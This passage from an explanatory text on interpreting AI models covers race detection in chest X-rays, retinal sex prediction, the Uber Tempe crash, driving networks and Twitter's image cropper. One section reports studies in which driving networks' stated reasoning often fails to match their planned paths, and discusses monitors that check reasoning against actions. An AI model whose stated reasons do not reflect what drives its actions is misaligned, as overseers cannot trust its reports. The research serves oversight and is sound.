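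One result in the article doesn't fit well with the others. When the researchers trained a network on MIMIC-CXR images selected so that diseases were equally common in each race, the AUC was only 0.75. Taken at face value, the AUC fell nearly half of the way from 0.97 to 0.5, the score for guessing. Balancing a collection usually means discarding images, so a smaller training set might have caused the drop. The main text does not discuss the drop.

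### Blurred, filtered and cropped X-rays

The researchers also looked for where in the image the information was. They passed X-rays through a low-pass filter, which keeps coarse shapes and blurs the rest, or a high-pass filter, which keeps only fine texture. The networks' accuracy fell only after heavy blurring. With high-pass filtering, the networks still did well on images that the team's radiologists could not recognise as X-rays.

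Shrinking the images had little effect down to 160 by 160 pixels, where the AUC was above 0.95. The networks did better than chance even at 4 by 4 pixels. In separate tests, the AUC was 0.74 to 0.80 on noisy images and 0.64 to 0.72 on blurred ones.

No part of the body was essential. Networks did better when shown everything except the lungs than when shown only the lungs, and they did best with the whole image. When the researchers divided X-rays into nine squares, removing any one made little difference, and in most cases the networks did nearly as well with a single square as with the full picture. Even after they covered the regions that attribution maps had marked as important, the AUC stayed at 0.67 or higher.

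Some of these experiments trained a new network on the altered images, so they show that coarse shapes and fine texture each contain information about race, but not which of them the original network used. Removing cues one at a time can also understate how much each one matters, as in the invented example of the shoulder, elbow and wrist.

### How much later work accounts for

A cue that remains detectable in a ninth of the picture may be a property of the whole image, such as its contrast. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, investigated whether race could be identified from the brightness of the pixels rather than the structures they depict. They used counts of how many pixels had each shade of grey, which would stay the same if the pixels were shuffled. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact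 of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, cite the result as showing that race classification is feasible from these counts alone. This falls short of explaining the 0.97, and it doesn't identify the cause, since the shades depend on the patient's body, the exposure and the machine's software.

Lotter (2024) studied acquisition settings, meaning how hospital staff take and process the X-ray. Sutariya and Petersen report that view position is among the major contributors to race detection. Staff normally X-ray patients from behind if they can stand, and from in front, often in bed, if they are too ill to stand. If the proportions differ between races, the view gives a network a clue to race that is unrelated to anatomy. Gichoya and colleagues' tests with a single machine don't rule this out, because one machine can take both views. Lotter also found that correcting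 for acquisition settings reduced underdiagnosis in disease models. Sutariya and Petersen do not say what share of the AUC view position explains.

*RadDiff* (2026) describes in words how two sets of radiology images differ. After comparing X-rays of White and Asian patients, it concludes that race prediction is "largely driven by non-biological confounders". This is plausible, but a list of differences only identifies possible causes. To measure how much of the prediction they explain, researchers would have to equalise each one across the two sets and record how far the AUC falls.

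Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022), in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, came closest to doing this, using ultrasound videos of the heart. Their networks recognised sex well but race poorly, with AUCs for race of 0.63 to 0.71 at a hospital that had not supplied the training data. The researchers chose training sets in which sex was increasingly tied to race. With the sexes balanced, a network distinguished White from non-White patients with an AUC of 0.57. As the White patients became all male and the non-White patients all female, its AUC approached 0.84, the figure for recognising sex. Tying race to age had a similar effect.

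This shows that a network will use such a cue if it is strong enough, but the natural imbalance was slight, and matching the sexes lowered the AUC only from 0.59 to 0.57. A simple formula using only the patients' recorded diagnoses reached 0.62, about as good as the networks at the same hospital. For heart ultrasound, other illnesses could therefore account for nearly all of the network's performance. For chest X-rays, diagnoses alone gave at most 0.61 and the images 0.97, so most of the effect remains unexplained.

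A network trained to find disease may not use race, even though networks can be trained to detect it. Sutariya and Petersen trained a network to diagnose chest X-rays, froze it, and trained a small addition to predict race from its internal description of each image. The AUC was 0.639 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.623 on CheXpert, far lower than for networks trained directly on race. They also cite Glocker and colleagues, who found that disease networks held about as much information on race as a network trained on everyday photographs, which suggests that the disease networks learned little about race from learning to diagnose.

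Cropping the X-rays to a box around the lungs lowered the CheXpert figure to 0.593, removing about a quarter of its margin above chance. Blacking out everything except the lungs lowered it to 0.566, removing nearly half. Cropping hardly affected diagnosis, while blacking out reduced the diagnostic AUC from 0.742 to 0.696. Sutariya and Petersen conclude that cropping can reduce racial encoding, but it made no difference on MIMIC-CXR (0.641). The cropped images may contain as much information about race as before, in a form that transfers less well between hospitals.

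Gichoya and colleagues write that AI models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different health outcomes, but they had not tested this and say their study established no new disparities. Inside Precision Medicine reports on a later study in *Nature Medicine* that points the same way. In that study, the models best at predicting demographics were also the worst at diagnosing some groups, but a shared cause, such as differences in how hospitals image those groups, could produce both results. The public heard the stronger message, as in MIT EECS's *Artificial intelligence predicts patients’ race from their medical images*, which quotes the view that the paper should make people reconsider "whether we are ready to bring AI to the bedside".

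### Sex from photographs of the retina

Detecting sex is less puzzling than detecting race, because male and female bodies do differ. Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues trained networks on retinal photographs from 284,335 patients to predict risk factors for heart disease, including sex (*Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, 2017; journal version 2018). The AUC for sex was 0.97 in both groups of test patients.

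To see which parts of the image carried the information, the researchers made attention maps. Ophthalmologists who had not been told which prediction each map belonged to examined 100 images and found that the maps for sex mainly marked the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. The maps came from separate, smaller networks because the best network, which scored 0.97, had no attention mechanism. They may therefore be poor evidence of what that network used.

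In 2020, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues pointed out in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* that nobody had yet replicated the result. The following year, Korot and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.93 in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs*. Their network was right on 85.4 per cent of healthy eyes but only 69.4 per cent of eyes with disease in the fovea, the spot of sharpest vision. This suggests that the network used the fovea, though disease could also have lowered accuracy by affecting the quality of the photographs.

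Known anatomy explains part of the effect. According to *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters*, a formula based on measurements such as the course of the blood vessels, the shape of the optic disc and the colour around it predicted sex in young adults with an AUC of 0.779. That is about three fifths of the way from guessing (0.5) to the network's 0.97, though the comparison is rough because the patients were different.

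### From a map to a checked explanation

In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) started from a network instead of a list of known anatomy. They used the network's attribution maps only as a source of ideas, and took five steps to get from the maps to a claim about eyes.

1. They trained a network on photographs of healthy eyes, so that it could not use sex differences in eye disease. It reached AUCs of 0.658 and 0.728 on two test sets. A copy trained on shuffled labels scored 0.480 and 0.422.
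2. They looked for patterns in what the network responded to. The attribution maps marked the optic disc and blood vessels. When software altered photographs to look more male to the network, it added thick tubes resembling vessels and sharpened the disc. From this they wrote down 14 measurable hypotheses, for example that the ring around the optic disc is darker in men.
3. They measured all 14 on 100 photographs that the network had never seen. Nine showed a significant difference in the expected direction.
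4. They measured those nine again on 400 further photographs, correcting for the number of tests. Five held up: men had a darker ring around the disc, more vessel branches, more branching points, a greater total length of vessel, and more vessel coverage in one quarter of the retina.
5. They taught the differences to 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal images, in about 15 minutes, and tested them before and after.

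The repeated measurement matters because researchers who test many ideas can get a significant result by luck. If none of the 14 differences were real and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the usual 5 per cent level would be 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51 per cent.

The method also tolerates unreliable maps. Delavari and colleagues used Guided GradCAM, which failed Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation test and might outline vessels regardless of what a network had learned. A misleading map would have wasted their time on a false hypothesis, but the measurements would have exposed it. The danger is that the maps omit a cue, because researchers don't measure a cue they have no hypothesis about.

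The five findings overlap, because branches, branching points and total length all measure how much of the vessel network is visible. The hospital's last 500 photographs seem to have come from 367 patients. If so, some patients contributed photographs of both eyes, and the statistical test treated these as independent, which makes the results look somewhat more certain than they are.

In the teaching experiment, participants saw one male and one female eye and tried to pick the male. Before training, the ophthalmologists were right 51.6 per cent of the time and the others 52.0 per cent, no better than guessing. Afterwards both groups reached about 66 per cent, according to the Centre for Brain Health's *Novel AI model explains retinal sex difference*. These percentages can be compared directly with the network's AUCs of 0.658 and 0.728, because an AUC measures how often the male is correctly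 chosen from a random pair. The training included 50 practice pairs with the right answers, so participants may also have picked up cues that were not in the descriptions. A group that had only the practice would have shown how much the descriptions helped.

Delavari and colleagues thus showed that male and female retinas differ in ways people can learn, but not that the network uses those differences. They could have tested this by lightening the ring around the disc in a man's photograph and checking whether the network's score for "male" fell. Their network, trained on a few thousand photographs, was also much less accurate than Poplin and colleagues', trained on nearly 1.8 million. The larger study's AUC of 0.97, compared with 0.73, may depend on cues that Delavari and colleagues' network never learned.

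The same group has begun again with diabetic eye disease in *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025). They matched male and female patients for age, ethnicity, blood sugar and severity of disease, and their networks recognised sex with AUCs of 0.72 and 0.75. The maps marked the centre of the retina in women and the optic disc and outer vessels in men. The researchers suggest that the disease may progress differently in the two sexes, but warn that the maps show regions, not the features within them. This work has reached the second step and does not justify changing anyone's treatment.

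How networks detect race in X-rays would be harder to study this way. A map can highlight the optic disc, but it has no particular place to mark if the cue is the contrast of the whole image.

### Whether tested accuracy is enough

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine can accept opaque tools once tests have shown that they are reliable. Doctors have often prescribed drugs because trials showed that they worked, without knowing why. Relying on a convincing mechanism can even harm patients, and *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* collects examples from this side of the debate. Drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats increased deaths among patients who had had a heart attack, contrary to what doctors expected from the mechanism. Surgeons preferred radical mastectomy because they thought that removing as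 much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer returning, until trials showed that the theory was false.

The difficulty is deciding what to test. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) examined 299 chest X-ray models and found no significant race difference in AUC in any of them. But the false positive rate, the share of healthy patients whom a model flags as ill, differed significantly by race in 259 models on MIMIC-CXR and 140 on CheXpert. A model can have the same AUC for two groups but different false positive rates. Suppose it scores two healthy patients in one group 0.1 and 0.3, and two ill ones 0.5 and 0.7. In another group, every score is 0.2 higher. The model ranks the patients perfectly in both groups, but if it flags everyone above 0.4, it wrongly flags one of the two healthy patients in the second group and neither in the first.

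London could fairly answer that better testing revealed this problem without anyone knowing what the models had learned. Gichoya and colleagues also recommend auditing models by race, sex and age. But an audit covers only the groups and conditions that someone thought to include. If a model relies on how a hospital takes its X-rays, a change in routine could suddenly make it unreliable, as new crops did to He and colleagues' hand network. Testing is therefore a good basis for using a tool where it was tested, but a weaker basis for using it elsewhere.

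Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in the same year that developers should build interpretable models for high-stakes decisions from the start. An explanation added afterwards is in effect another model, and if it always matched the original, nobody would need the original. The retinal attention maps illustrate her point because they came from different networks than the predictions did. Rudin also denied that interpretable models must be less accurate.

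For the retina, at least, nobody seems to have built an interpretable model that is nearly as good. The formula based on measured anatomy reached 0.779. Delavari and colleagues also describe an earlier study that used BagNet, a network designed to be interpretable. In that study, the optic disc provided most of the evidence for men and the macula, the central region, provided most of it for women, but the researchers could not say which features in those regions mattered. Rudin's advice is still reasonable for a diagnosis where a readable model performs as well, but developers can find out whether one does only by trying to build it.

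Emily Sullivan, another philosopher, argued in 2022 that what prevents people from learning from a model is a lack of evidence linking the patterns it uses to the phenomenon in the world, rather than the model's complexity. On this view, a complete circuit diagram of the X-ray network would not be enough, because it might trace the answer to a pattern of grey without showing whether the pattern came from patients' bodies or from the way hospitals photograph them. Lotter and Duffy and colleagues supplied some of that evidence by studying hospital practice and patient records, and Delavari and colleagues supplied some for the retina with measurements of eyes, all without having to decipher a network's parameters.

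Sullivan is concerned with what scientists can learn from a model, and for that purpose she seems to be right. A developer also needs to know which cues a particular network uses. The darker ring around the optic disc in men is a real difference whether or not any network uses it. If a clinic buys a new camera that brightens that part of the picture, the developer has to know whether the network depends on the ring, and can't find that out by measuring more eyes.

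## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe and the inspection of driving systems since

The researchers who studied race detection in X-rays had only an image and a final answer to work with. A driving system built from separate programs leaves more evidence, because developers can log the result each program passes to the next. After the fatal Uber crash in Tempe in 2018, investigators used such a log to reconstruct what the car's perception system had reported.

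On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo XC90 with Uber's own sensors and software, was driving itself at about 44 mph. An Uber operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The main source on the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

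### Ten seconds of data, six of them about the woman

The car scanned its surroundings with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Software combined the readings and labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted where the object would go, and a planner steered and braked to avoid it. This is what the car recorded about the woman:

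| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | |
| 5.2 | Other | Stays still | |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays still | |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between staying still and the left lane | |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays still | |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | |
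| 1.5 | Other | Stays still, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow gently |

The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact and tracked her until the crash. But it never classified her as a pedestrian, and for the first four seconds it did not predict that she would move in front of the car.

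### How changing labels led to a failure to brake

NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the same investigation, describes how the labels affected the driving. The software's prediction of an object's path depended on the goal assigned to its label. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would continue along that lane. It gave "other" objects no goal, treated them as stationary, and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's way. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no goal either, but the software could use their measured speed to predict that they would cross, as long as it kept labelling them as pedestrians.

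Whenever an object's label changed, the software also stopped using the object's earlier positions. Suppose three readings, taken half a second apart, place an object 6.0, 5.3 and then 4.6 metres to the left of the car's lane. The object is approaching at 1.4 metres per second and should enter the lane in about 3.3 seconds. If its label changes at the third reading, the software has only the last position to use. It cannot calculate a speed from one position, so it predicts that the object will stay where it is.

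In Tempe, the software repeatedly changed its label for a woman walking across the road and discarded her tracking history each time. Sometimes the label "vehicle" or "bicycle" lasted long enough for a new history to form, and the software then predicted that she would travel along the lane. Its predictions therefore showed her either standing still or moving parallel to the car.

Other rules limited emergency braking, because Uber was worried about false alarms. If avoiding a collision required a deceleration of more than 7 metres per second squared, or one that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed, the software delayed braking for one second. This gave it time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but it did so without alerting her. After that second, the car braked as hard as the limits allowed only if this would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an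 alarm and slowed gently.

A rough calculation shows how much the bad predictions cost. To stop from speed v within distance s, a car needs a constant deceleration of

a = v² / (2s).

At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was travelling at 20.0 metres per second, 74 metres from the point of impact, and could have stopped before that point by braking at only 2.7 metres per second squared. At 1.2 seconds, it was travelling at 19.3 metres per second with about 22 metres left, and needed to brake at 8.5 metres per second squared to stop in time. This was over the limit of 7, so the one-second hold began.

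Even without the hold, braking within Uber's limits from that moment would have reduced the impact speed only from 39 mph to roughly 35. The earlier seconds, when moderate braking would have been enough, probably mattered more.

### Why the labels changed

The investigators' explanation combines a description of the system's design with logged intermediate outputs. It is more trustworthy than an attribution map because the system used the logged labels to predict paths. An engineer can work through the rules or run the software to find out what would have happened with a steady "pedestrian" label.

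The final report does not adequately explain the labels the system gave the woman. It comes closest when it states that the system never classified her as a pedestrian, or predicted her path correctly, because she was crossing away from a crosswalk and the design did not consider jaywalkers. This accounts well for the predicted path, but it is a poor explanation of the label. The software had a rule for pedestrians away from crosswalks, so it must have been able to label people there as pedestrians. The missing crosswalk also doesn't explain why the label kept switching between vehicle, other and bicycle.

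The NTSB mentions machine learning only in general terms and does not describe how the classifier was built or trained. A person beside a bicycle, seen from the side, may not have closely matched any shape the classifier had learned. Uber could have tested this by deleting the bicycle from the recorded sensor data and running the classifier again. If the label had then settled on "pedestrian", its engineers would have known to collect more examples of people pushing bicycles.

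### Repairs that did not need the missing explanation

Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes and to consider that pedestrians may cross anywhere. It phased out the one-second hold and allowed the car to brake even if this would only soften a collision. It raised the limit on how quickly braking could build up from 5 to 20 metres per second cubed.

Keeping the history is a good fix because it makes the car less dependent on a classifier whose mistakes nobody has publicly explained. But the label still affects the prediction through the object's goal, so a wrong label can give the planner a wrong prediction, especially if the object has just come into view.

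Uber reran the crash data on software from September 2018. It told the NTSB that the new version would have labelled the woman a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it. The new version also contained other changes and labelled her correctly, so the rerun cannot show whether keeping the history would have been enough if the labels had continued to switch. Running the old classifier with the new history rule would have tested that.

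Uber also reported that removing the hold had not caused more false alarms. By then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, so this is weak evidence about a car travelling at 45 mph.

### The operator and the company

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause of the crash, not the perception system. Her phone, which was streaming a television show, had distracted her throughout the trip. She looked down towards it for 34 per cent of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads. She last looked down about 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about 1 second before it. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

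The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to deal with their growing complacency as contributing causes, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. Uber had gone from two operators per car to one about five months earlier. Cameras faced the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. The company had no safety division or company safety plan. The NTSB also listed the pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

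Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, found on a test track that a standard XC90 either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed considerably before hitting it.

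These causes deserve more weight than the changing label, because wrong labels were foreseeable. Uber's operators had reported that people sometimes crossed the road away from crosswalks, and their training covered such crossings. Uber still relied on one person to watch a machine that seldom failed. People are very poor at this kind of monitoring, and the NTSB notes that they are more likely to become complacent as the machine improves. Explaining the classifier's mistake might have led Uber to correct it, but the car would still have had one poorly supervised operator and no working backup for the next mistake.

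The agency recommended that Uber's unit complete a formal system for managing safety. NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* lists the recommendation as closed in April 2024, after another developer acquired the unit.

### If a single network had been driving

Investigators could explain the crash from the log because the software had to assign the woman a label and a predicted path before the planner could respond to her. An end-to-end driving network turns camera images directly into a path for the car, or into steering and braking commands. It may represent pedestrians internally, but its design does not require a label that engineers can look up. If such a network had been driving in Tempe, the basic log would have contained the images and a planned path straight ahead.

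Developers can train the network to produce additional outputs, such as boxes around pedestrians. These look like the labels from the Uber car, but the driving may not depend on them. If a system of separate programs drew a box around the woman and drove on, the fault would have come after detection, but in an end-to-end network, the part that computes the path may never have used the information behind the box. To find out, developers would have to remove that information from the network's internal description of the scene and check whether the path changed, as Sharma did with features in an aircraft classifier.

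The same problem arises when a network generates a written explanation of its decisions. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of such driving systems, notes that some compute the text and the path from the same visual features, without the path depending on the text. Designers do this because generating long explanations is too slow for driving in real time.

Replay is more reliable. Developers feed recorded images to the network again, change one thing, and check whether the path changes. If the car brakes once they have removed a bicycle, the bicycle affected the decision in that scene. This method explains the network's behaviour rather than its internal workings, and it works with any network. However, as soon as the car brakes, the recorded images no longer match what its cameras would see, so a simulator must generate the rest. An edited image can also contain traces of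 what was removed, such as a shadow or the red glow of a missing car's tail lights.

### Do the stated reasons affect the path?

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested four networks that write down their reasoning before producing a path. Two were versions of Nvidia's Alpamayo, which writes a single sentence, for example that it will move right because a stopped truck is blocking the left side of the lane. The other two, AutoVLA and ORION, write longer texts.

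The researchers kept the images the same, replaced the network's text with an edited version, and measured the average distance D between the new path and the original one. Because any change of wording might shift the path a little, they subtracted the shift caused by a harmless paraphrase. They then compared the result with the effect of blanking the cameras:

effect = (D with edited text − D with paraphrase) / D with blank cameras.

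For the newer Alpamayo, changing the stated decision moved the path by 0.639 more than a paraphrase did, and blanking the cameras moved it by 3.28, so the effect was 19 per cent. The table gives the effects of four edits, calculated from their results:

| Network | Text deleted | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Decision taken from another scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 26% | 10% | 1% | 4% |
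| ORION | 7% | −1% | 4% | 1% |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 7% | 15% | 3% | 2% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0% | 19% | 18% | 14% |

For AutoVLA and ORION, the presence of text mattered more than its content, though the ORION figures come from a different set of scenes. For Alpamayo-1.5, the content clearly had an effect, and a false reason could push the network off course. But deleting the sentence that gave its reason changed the path no more than paraphrasing it did, so the network could apparently plan nearly the same path without the true reason.

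Manalu and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is weakly coupled to the driving. But they compare the effect of changing the text with the effect of blanking every camera, which is a drastic change, and this may make the coupling look weaker than it is. Changing "move slightly right" to "move slightly left" would shift the path by only a metre or so, even if the network followed the text exactly. It would be fairer to compare each shift with the shift the new text called for.

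They also checked, without editing anything, whether the networks drove in the direction they had stated. On one set of scenes, AutoVLA's path ended on the stated side in 187 of 202 cases. Alpamayo-1.5's did so in only 71 of 155 and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121, both close to chance. The end of the path is a crude measure, since a car can move right around a truck and then return to its lane or follow a bend to the left. But paths labelled "left" should still end further left on average than those labelled "right", and for Alpamayo-1.5 the medians differed by only a centimetre.

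AutoVLA's high score does not show that its text faithfully explains its driving either. The model also receives driving instructions, so an instruction to turn left could produce both the word "left" and the left turn. This would explain why its words matched its path so well even though changing the words had little effect on the path.

In another experiment, the researchers removed the object named in a network's explanation from the images, along with its shadows and reflections, and ran the network again. The new text no longer mentioned the object, which suggests that the networks base their descriptions on the images. But the planned path did not always match the new text. In one example, Alpamayo-1.5's stated decision changed from moving right to moving left, but its planned path stayed almost the same. The paper does not report how often this happened.

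### Training for consistent explanations

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) distinguish reasoning that improves driving from faithful reasoning. They had an annotator compare Alpamayo's reasons in 200 samples before and after a training stage that rewarded better driving. The paths often improved even when the reasons stayed the same or got worse.

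The team, which includes an Nvidia researcher, then trained a network using a second model, Pinocchio. Pinocchio checks whether the description fits the scene, whether each step of the reasoning fits the one before, and whether the path fits the stated decision. The resulting network was 1.6 times as responsive as a leading alternative in artificially edited scenes of rare situations. That could make it a better driver, but Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that a network could pass all of these checks and still compute its path without using the text.

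How well a network answers questions about a scene is also poor evidence of how well it drives. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models which things in a scene affected the car and how the car would have behaved if those things had been different. The best model answered 70.6 per cent correctly, and four did worse than guessing. Models that answered more accurately did not tend to predict better paths in the altered scenes. With so few models, the comparison could easily have missed a moderate relationship, and the reference paths came from software because the altered scenes had no real drives to record.

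These studies cover only some of the networks in development. Manalu and colleagues mention Waymo's EMMA, which also produces both language and driving plans, but did not test it. For the networks they did test, engineers should treat a stated reason for the driving as a hypothesis and check it by replay.

### Arguing for safety without reading the network

Developers who cannot interpret a driving network can still make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in particular conditions. To show that a car is safe around pedestrians at night, they might claim that it brakes in time on nearly all tested crossings, that a separate system brakes when the network doesn't, and that monitoring will detect a decline in performance. Each claim needs its own evidence, but none depends on knowing which features the network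 uses. This extends the argument that tested reliability can be enough in medicine by adding protection for when the tested part fails.

A backup system can make up for much of what developers don't know about the network, provided the two fail at different times. Suppose the network misses one pedestrian in 10,000 and the backup misses one in 100. If their failures are independent, both miss the same person once in a million encounters. But if the network's misses all happen in poor light, where the backup misses one person in five, both fail once in 50,000 encounters, or 20 times as often. Developers therefore need to test the backup on the cases the network gets wrong, as well as on average.

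The human backup in Tempe was not independent of the software either, because software that usually worked could make the operator less attentive. A careful safety case would have needed evidence that operators stayed alert for a whole shift, and Uber could have checked this by watching its own recordings.

*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) studies how monitoring software could check, while a car is moving, whether the car's path matches the reasoning its network gives. This is difficult because the reasoning refers to things in the scene, such as a truck to be passed, while the path is a list of coordinates. Such software could catch a car that drives on after its network outputs a decision to stop, but not one that drives on after its network fails to detect a pedestrian and gives a plausible reason for continuing.

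### Events too rare to test

Critics object that the worst failures may be too rare to appear in testing. If a car causes deaths at a constant rate r per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is

exp(−rn).

Human drivers in the United States cause about one death per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a self-driving car is at least as safe, its developers would need about 300 million miles without a death, because a car with the human death rate would have about a 5 per cent chance (exp(−3)) of driving that far without one. After a major software update, it would be unclear how many of those miles still counted as evidence.

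Uber's fleet had driven the 11.2-mile Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash, a total of about 560,000 miles. A car ten times as deadly as a human driver would have about a 95 per cent chance of covering that distance without killing anyone, so a clean record on the route would have been very weak evidence that the cars were safe.

Developers can stage rare events on a test track, as Thatcham did, or simulate thousands of variations, rather than wait for them to happen on public roads. Like audits of medical models, these tests cover only dangers that someone has thought of, but a pedestrian away from a crosswalk was one such danger.

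Developers can also look for less serious events that come before a crash. Repeated label changes are presumably much more common than collisions, and the Uber car logged them. Engineers could have counted how often an object's label changed three times in two seconds, looked at what the planner did next, and found the problem with the discarded history without anyone being hurt. With an end-to-end network, they can still search for hard braking, operator interventions, or abrupt changes in the planned path. But none of these signs will appear if the network consistently fails to respond to someone at the side of the road and that person happens not to step out.

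## Twitter's image cropping: a company explains its model to the public

In January 2018, Twitter, the social network now called X, began using a neural network to choose which part of a large photograph people saw in their timelines. In September 2020, users began posting examples in which it cropped photographs to show White faces rather than Black ones. Twitter could stop using the system, an option a carmaker does not have with pedestrian detection. Over the following year, Twitter explained how the system worked and measured how it treated different groups, but it never established why the network scored some faces higher than others.

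### From eye movements to a preview

Twitter described the new cropper in an engineering post. The old cropper had looked for the most prominent face, but it often missed faces and sometimes detected faces that weren't there. The new one predicted saliency, meaning how likely a person is to look at each part of a picture. Researchers measure saliency with eye trackers, which record where a viewer looks. People tend to look at faces, text, animals and areas of high contrast.

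The best networks trained on eye-tracking recordings were too slow for the millions of pictures that users uploaded every day. Twitter's engineers therefore trained a smaller network to imitate several large networks' predictions of where people look, and added some eye-tracking data from third parties. They also removed parts of the network that needed a lot of computation and contributed little. The result was about ten times as fast, but a preference for certain faces could have entered at any of these stages.

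*Image Cropping on Twitter* (Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, 2021), a study by three Twitter employees, describes the remaining steps. The network scored every point in a grid laid over the picture. Researchers call these scores a saliency map. They use the same name for attribution maps, but here the map is the network's own output. If the left and right halves of the map were nearly the same, the program showed the middle of the picture. Otherwise it found the highest-scoring point and trimmed either the width or the height, keeping that point as close to the centre of the preview as possible.

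Suppose someone uploads a picture 640 pixels wide and 3,000 high, with Anna's face 400 pixels from the top and Ben's 2,600. The preview is 640 pixels wide and 360 high. The highest score on Anna's face is 0.52 and the highest on Ben's is 0.51, so the program centres the preview on Anna and shows only rows 220 to 580. This cuts Ben out completely, although his score is only 2 per cent lower. If better light had raised his score to 0.53, the program would have centred the preview on him and cut Anna out.

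Every upload of the same picture gets the same preview, so if 10,000 people share this one, Ben appears in none of the previews. Yee and colleagues call the effect argmax bias, after the mathematical term for picking whatever has the highest value. As a remedy, they consider picking the point at random, with each point's probability proportional to its score. If these were the only two points, Ben would be in 49.5 per cent of the previews. But users could not know in advance who would appear, and the software would occasionally choose a dull corner.

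### Users' tests and a reply based on 200 trials

On Friday 18 September 2020, according to Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes* (2021), a White PhD student named Colin Madland tweeted that Twitter's image previews favoured his face over a Black colleague's. Other users tested their own pictures over the weekend. One widely shared picture was very tall and narrow, with a large white block separating Barack Obama from the Republican senator Mitch McConnell. Twitter's preview showed McConnell. Masters of Media's *Who gets previewed?* (2020) explained that readers had to click on a preview to see the rest of the picture.

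These examples showed that the cropper could leave out a Black face, but not that it did so more often than it left out a White one, because people share striking results and not the others. Twitter first replied that its tests before release had found no evidence of racial or gender bias. NPR's *Twitter announces changes to image cropping amid bias concern* (2020) reports that the company also said it had "more analysis to do".

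On 1 October the company described those tests in *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (Twitter, 2020). In each trial it had combined two faces in one image and recorded which face had the highest-scoring point. It compared White faces with Black, Indian and Asian ones, and men with women, with 200 trials per comparison. Twitter called its failure to publish the method at launch an oversight and promised users more control over their previews.

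Two hundred trials are too few to detect a moderate preference. In 95 out of 100 tests of that size, a cropper with no preference would choose either group between 43 and 57 per cent of the time. Twitter later found that its cropper preferred White faces in 54 per cent of pairs, and a test with 200 trials would miss a preference of that size about four times in five. The company's first reply was probably true, but it was weak evidence that the cropper was fair.

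### Ten thousand pairs of celebrities

For the larger study, Yee and colleagues collected photographs of celebrities from Wikidata, a public database that also records people's gender and ethnic group. They sorted the photographs into Black women, Black men, White women and White men, with 213 to 1,348 in each group. For each of the six pairings of groups, they joined 10,000 random pairs of photographs side by side and recorded which photograph in each pair contained the highest-scoring point.

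Without any preference, each group would win half the time. Women won 58 per cent of comparisons with men, and White people won 54 per cent of comparisons with Black people. White women won 63.5 per cent of comparisons with Black men, the largest difference reported. Rescaling all the photographs to the same height made no significant difference.

A small difference in scores is enough to produce a preference of 54 per cent. The share of pairs won is much the same quantity as the AUC in the X-ray study, and by the same bell-curve formula, a rate of 54 per cent means the groups' average scores differ by only 0.14 standard deviations. Most of the variation is between individuals, but because the system always chooses the highest score, even this slight difference makes one group appear more often.

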